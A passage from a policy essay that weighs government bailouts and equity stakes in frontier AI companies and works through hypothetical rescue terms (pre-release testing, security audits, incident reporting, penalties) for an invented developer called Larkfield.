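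Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day, Sam Altman said that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports. A day after that, officials speaking anonymously said the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

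OpenAI had already asked for other kinds of help. In March 2025 it urged the White House to offer tax credits and loans to companies building AI infrastructure, and in October it asked for a wider chip tax credit, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objects to using tax credits or loan guarantees in a way that leaves taxpayers with the risk and executives and investors with the gains, but she does not oppose them as such.

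In 2026 the discussion moved from guarantees to ownership. President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed Public Wealth Fund (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). By July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a national fund, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised by Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

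Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would give the public half ownership of large AI companies through a one-time 50% tax paid in shares. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress. They would vote the shares and could use them to block harmful decisions. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. Critics told The Center Square that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The companies would receive no support in return and could not refuse the tax, so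 the bill does not rely on conditions.

None of this has led to a rescue of a frontier developer or a public stake in one. In an interview *TIME* published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading labs. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

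### The case for refusing any rescue

The fullest argument against a rescue is *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Matthew Scherer. It finds that people who want a bailout usually make two claims. One is that the company is too important to fail, either in itself or because the damage from its collapse would spread. The other is that the company deserves saving, because it is basically sound or the victim of an outside shock.

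Scherer rejects both for AI. The companies chose to borrow and build far ahead of their revenues, so they would be responsible for their own losses. Their failure would also spread less than a bank's, because banks hold large amounts of each other's assets. Bankruptcy freezes those assets, so one bank's collapse can leave customers of other banks without their money. A software company's bankruptcy has no such direct effect. If a crash hurt workers and households, Scherer would have the government deal with that through other policies. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, also sees no parallel with the banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

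The report's claim that AI is not strategically important has become harder to defend since the Pentagon fought Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. But the main objection, moral hazard, does not depend on how important AI is. A company takes bigger risks if it expects someone else to cover its losses. An investment with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $12 billion loses $1 billion on average, so a sensible company turns it down. If the company expects the government to absorb $8 billion of any loss, the same investment earns the company $3 billion on average. For AI, this is a safety problem as well as a financial one, because much of the extra spending would go on training more powerful models sooner.

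Conditions can make this worse by making a bailout look respectable. A legislator who would never vote to give $30 billion to an AI company might vote for a package with strict limits on pay and a chapter on safety, only to find that the limits do little. General Motors had taken more than $17 billion of rescue money by March 2009, when its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, left with a $20 million severance package. According to Scherer, the limits in the 2008 rescue law did not stop payments that companies had already promised. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors the executive branch, asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstance, which would rule out even a rescue with excellent conditions.

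The opponents also have a political argument. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, contend that the Obama administration was hobbled by the perception that it had saved the bankers and held nobody accountable. They think Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to do the same for AI executives.

AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun. It points to tax breaks for data centres, direct investments in AI companies, help with foreign sales and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) adds a pending bill on construction permits. The institute defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, but much of this support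 arrived while the industry was booming, so the word doesn't quite fit. The measures still matter to anyone drafting conditions, because each one makes the companies a little less likely to need an open rescue, and a government that wants to avoid a fight over terms can keep adding to them.

### Why draft the terms anyway

Governments often refuse a rescue and then change their minds within days, and the best example is in Scherer's own history. The rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 was so unpopular that officials let Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September. They rescued AIG almost immediately afterwards, and Congress created TARP 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

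The technology industry has already seen a rescue arranged in a single weekend. Regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. Some of its wealthy customers spent the weekend warning that the whole technology industry was at risk, and by Sunday evening regulators had guaranteed every deposit, including those far above the insured limit of $250,000. Nobody could write a testing regime for frontier models in that time. If officials have no draft ready, they will probably use whatever terms are at hand, as officials did in TARP with a standard investor's clause on missed dividends.

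Soon after Friar's remark, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, asked what the public should expect in return for federal support (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). A company negotiating in a crisis will have prepared its own answer to that question.

Drafting early has a drawback, because published terms might persuade lenders that a rescue is coming, and they would then lend more freely to risky developers. The damage depends on who loses under the terms. The draft will encourage risk-taking if shareholders expect to keep most of their investment. Shareholders who expect to lose nearly all of it won't be reassured by the prospect of a rescue, though lenders may still hope for one.

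The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler offers a partial answer to the objection. The government lent them money to keep operating during bankruptcy, and they got through it in weeks, though the process can take years. The factories kept running, but the old shareholders and many creditors took losses. A government could do the same for an AI developer and attach its safety terms to the bankruptcy loan. The loan would also pay the people who guard the model weights during the months when a failing company might be tempted to lay them off.

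### When the safety regulator owns shares

In the *TIME* interview, Trump said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. He also repeated his opposition to AI regulation, which he said could put companies out of business.

Even a small stake can give a government a strong financial reason to regulate leniently. Scherer puts OpenAI's value at $840 billion in early 2026, so a 5% stake would have been worth $42 billion. If a safety rule delayed a model and lowered the company's value by 2%, the government would lose $840 million on paper. Under the Sanders bill, a 2% fall across the industry would cost the fund $140 billion and cut the annual payout by about $20 a person. Voters who receive a cheque from AI companies might come to see safety rules as a threat to that money.

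Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the stake could conflict with the government's role as regulator. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, among other things. On that reading, a donated 5% reverses the usual condition on public money, because the company is paying the government for lenient treatment.

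Ownership could also make AI safer. A government bears the cost of a disaster in a way that a private investor does not, so it may vote its shares for caution, as Sanders intends. In a clip that Rupar (2026) posted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the government and the public need "a stake" in the technology. He gave this as the reason Anthropic had supported regulation, so he seems to have meant a say in how companies build AI rather than a shareholding.

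Ordinary shares might not give their holder much say. A nonprofit holds 26% of OpenAI's stock but can appoint the whole board, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026). At Anthropic, a trust holds a special share that lets it appoint most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds another special share with 50.1% of the votes. If the Sanders fund received half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have only about a quarter of the votes, unless the law overrode this structure.

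Porcaro points out that a government could try to seize just those two special shares in an emergency. They carry no claim on the company's profits, so the compensation might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking. Nobody has tested this theory in court, and engineers might leave a company that the government had taken over. Still, the people who control a company can be different from those with a financial stake in it, and a rescue contract has to bind the ones with control.

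Preferred stock with a fixed dividend reduces the conflict, because it pays the same whether the company releases a model in March or in June. The government still loses money if the company fails, so the department that manages the investment shouldn't also decide whether the company has broken a safety term. In the example below, a separate safety trustee makes that decision. The disadvantage of a fixed dividend is that the public can't make a gain like the one on Intel.

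### Terms for an invented developer

Larkfield is an invented company with one of the world's most capable models, computing contracts it can no longer pay for and no willing lenders. Congress passes a rescue law, and the Treasury agrees to buy $30 billion of Larkfield's preferred stock in $10 billion tranches at signing, after one year and after two years. The stock pays an 8% dividend and comes without warrants. The law creates the safety trustee and sets aside $150 million for inspections, half a percent of the rescue.

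| Term | What Larkfield agrees to | What follows a breach | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Give the named tester each covered model, with and without its safeguards, 30 days before release, and meet the agreed limits | The next tranche stops, and Larkfield owes a penalty set by law | Ten years after signing |
| Security audit | Pass an audit before each tranche and then every year, including an attempt to copy a decoy file stored with the weights | Most of the next tranche stops, and Larkfield has 60 days to fix the fault | When Larkfield no longer holds the weights of any covered model |
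| Incident reports | Tell the trustee within 72 hours of the first sign of an incident, and keep a full log that inspectors can read | $10 million for each day of delay | When nobody can get the model from Larkfield any more |
| Outside directors | Accept two directors chosen by the trustee after an untested release, an audit fault left unfixed or three late reports in a year | Two more directors after each further trigger | After 12 months without a breach |

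A covered model is any model at least as capable as the best one Larkfield had on the day it signed the contract. The definition includes updates, and models that an affiliate or later owner releases. The contract names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as tester and an independent evaluator as its substitute. If the center has not started work within ten days of receiving a model, the substitute takes over.

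The director clause needs the most care. Whoever controls Larkfield's board, whether a nonprofit, a trust or a group of founders, has to sign it, and the company has to change its charter before the first payment. Otherwise the trustee could demand two seats that the company had no power to grant. The new directors can see all test results and report them to the trustee, and Larkfield needs their consent to release a model that has not finished its tests. The appointments are automatic because the Treasury rarely used its discretion to appoint directors under TARP. TARP had a single threshold, but this clause adds directors after further breaches, and it gives the company a realistic way to get rid of them.

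### What skipping a test would cost

Eighteen months after signing, Larkfield has received $20 billion and has a new model ready. A competitor is about to release a similar one. Skipping the 30-day test would bring Larkfield an extra $2 billion. There is an 80% chance that the trustee would discover and prove the breach, and a 50% chance that officials would then act on it, so the chance of punishment is 40%.

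Suppose first that the contract has no penalty clause and Larkfield can't replace the last tranche. Without that $10 billion, it would have to abandon work it values at the same amount. Skipping the test therefore has an expected cost of 40% of $10 billion, or $4 billion. That is twice what Larkfield would gain by skipping it, so Larkfield runs the test.

Then markets recover, and private lenders offer Larkfield the same $10 billion for five years at four percentage points more than it pays the Treasury. Losing the tranche now costs it only the extra interest:

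$10 billion × 4% × 5 years = $2 billion

The expected cost of skipping the test falls to 40% of that, or $0.8 billion, and the gain is still $2 billion. So Larkfield skips the test, although the contract hasn't changed and the trustee is just as likely to catch it as before.

A penalty can restore the balance. Solving the test for compliance, p × (F + C) > G, for the penalty gives

F > G/p − C

With these numbers, the penalty has to exceed 2/0.4 − 2, or $3 billion. The true figure is slightly higher because Larkfield would pay the extra interest over five years. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year, that interest is worth only about $1.5 billion today, so the penalty has to exceed $3.5 billion.

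The penalty also has to grow as the Treasury pays out the money. The next table gives the minimum penalty at each stage, ignoring discounting and assuming that Larkfield loses all remaining support after a breach.

| When Larkfield considers skipping a test | Support still to come | Penalty needed if it cannot replace the money | Penalty needed if markets charge 4 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tranche | $20 billion | None | More than $1 billion |
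| After the second tranche | $10 billion | None | More than $3 billion |
| After the third tranche | Nothing | More than $5 billion | More than $5 billion |

The rescue law sets the penalty at $6 billion or three times the gain from the breach, whichever is larger, because the penalty alone must enforce the testing duty for the eight years after the Treasury's final payment. A penalty a little above $3 billion would be enough while the last tranche was unpaid, but not afterwards. The link to the gain matters if fiercer competition makes skipping a test more profitable. If skipping a test were worth $4 billion, a fixed penalty of $6 billion would cost Larkfield only $2.4 billion in expectation, whereas a penalty of three times the gain would cost it $4.8 billion.

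American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that punishes a breach instead of estimating the harm, so the penalty belongs in the statute. It also has to be one that a recently rescued company can pay. Demanding $6 billion in cash could push Larkfield back towards collapse, or lead it to cut its security team. The law therefore makes Larkfield pay in new shares, which the trustee must sell to private investors within a year so that the government does not become a long-term owner. If Larkfield is worth $60 billion, its existing shareholders lose a tenth of their holding. The managers who approved the release also forfeit that year's bonus.

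### Larkfield repays early

Suppose Larkfield runs the test. A few weeks later it finds investors who will accept a 6% return, and asks to repay the $20 billion and give up the last tranche. Switching to private capital would save it $400 million a year. The Treasury should agree, because it wants its money back and a company that can raise private capital no longer needs public money.

Under terms like TARP's, repayment would also end the safety duties. If Larkfield planned three more models and could gain $2 billion by skipping the test for each, repaying would be worth another $6 billion, which could justify it even if private money cost more than the Treasury's. Under the draft terms, the duties would last until their own end dates even if Larkfield repaid early, as the airlines' ban on buybacks did, so repayment would save Larkfield only the difference in dividends.

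After repayment, the expected penalty for skipping the test still exceeds the gain, but not by much. The expected penalty is 40% of $6 billion, or $2.4 billion, and the gain is $2 billion. If the chance of punishment fell to 30%, the expected penalty would be $1.8 billion and Larkfield would do better to skip the test. The trustee therefore has to keep inspecting for years after the company has stopped costing the public anything, which is why the law sets the inspection money aside at the start.

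Larkfield might also try to escape its duties by selling its models or going bankrupt. The contract allows it to transfer the weights only to a buyer that accepts the same duties. Bankruptcy law can let a company stop performing a burdensome contract, so legislation also imposes the main duties directly.

Lasting duties make the offer less attractive. If Larkfield expects to release four models in ten years and each test costs it $2 billion in lost advantage, the testing duty costs it $8 billion. A company that can't raise $30 billion anywhere else will accept that cost, but one that can borrow it privately for five years at an interest rate four percentage points higher would refuse, because the rescue would save it only $6 billion.

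### Larkfield fails an audit

Back at the first anniversary, when the second tranche is due, the auditor's team copies the decoy file and gets it out of the building without setting off an alarm. A thief could have taken the weights the same way. Larkfield says it will run out of cash in seven weeks.

If the contract let the Treasury choose only between paying $10 billion and paying nothing, the Treasury would probably pay rather than let a developer with poorly protected weights go bankrupt. Larkfield could then treat the audit as a formality.

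Under the draft, the trustee takes a less drastic step, holding back the tranche but releasing up to $1 billion a month for wages, electricity and security repairs. Larkfield may not start new training runs in the meantime. If the company fixes the fault within 60 days, it has received about $2 billion and gets the other $8 billion when it passes a second audit. If it does not, the trustee appoints the two directors. Larkfield can keep operating throughout, but it loses two months to its competitors, when a single month can be worth $2 billion.

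If this smaller, automatic response raised the chance of action from 50% to 90%, the overall chance of punishment would rise from 40% to 72%. In the earlier case, with $10 billion still to come and private lenders available, the penalty needed to make Larkfield test its model would fall from $3 billion to about $0.8 billion.

The auditor could also be wrong, or set an unreasonable standard. Larkfield can appeal to an independent expert, who must decide within ten days, and the monthly payments continue during the appeal.

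### A new government wants to waive the terms

In the third year, after the government has paid all $30 billion, a new administration takes office. It thinks the tests slow American companies down, and offers to drop them in exchange for 10% of Larkfield's shares. Larkfield readily agrees. Intel and the Commerce Department made a similar exchange in a single transaction.

The rescue law prohibits the government from trading the testing, security or reporting duties for money or shares, so the administration cannot sign the deal without going back to Congress. Any other change needs the trustee's consent and takes effect only 30 days after the government publishes it.

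The government can still decline to enforce the terms. If the chance that officials act on a proven breach falls from 50% to 10%, the overall chance of punishment is 8%. The penalty would then have to exceed $25 billion to deter a breach, and no government is likely to demand that from a company it has just spent $30 billion to save.

A cheaper option is for Congress to let state attorneys general sue for the penalty too. If there is a 40% chance that one of them acts when the federal government does not, the chance that somebody acts on a proven breach rises from 10% to 46%. The overall chance of punishment recovers to about 37%, so the penalty has to exceed only $5.4 billion, and the $6 billion in the law is enough again. This assumes that a state can prove the breach as easily as the trustee could, so the law has to give the states the trustee's records.

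The administration might also try to weaken the trustee by leaving the post empty or choosing someone who would never find a breach. Fixed terms of office and a rule that the deputy fills any vacancy would help. The inspection money is already in the trustee's account, and the substitute tester takes over if the government's own institute stops work.

No contract or statute can stop a new Congress from repealing all of this. But members would have to vote for the repeal in public and explain why a company that had needed $30 billion from taxpayers should no longer have to test its models.
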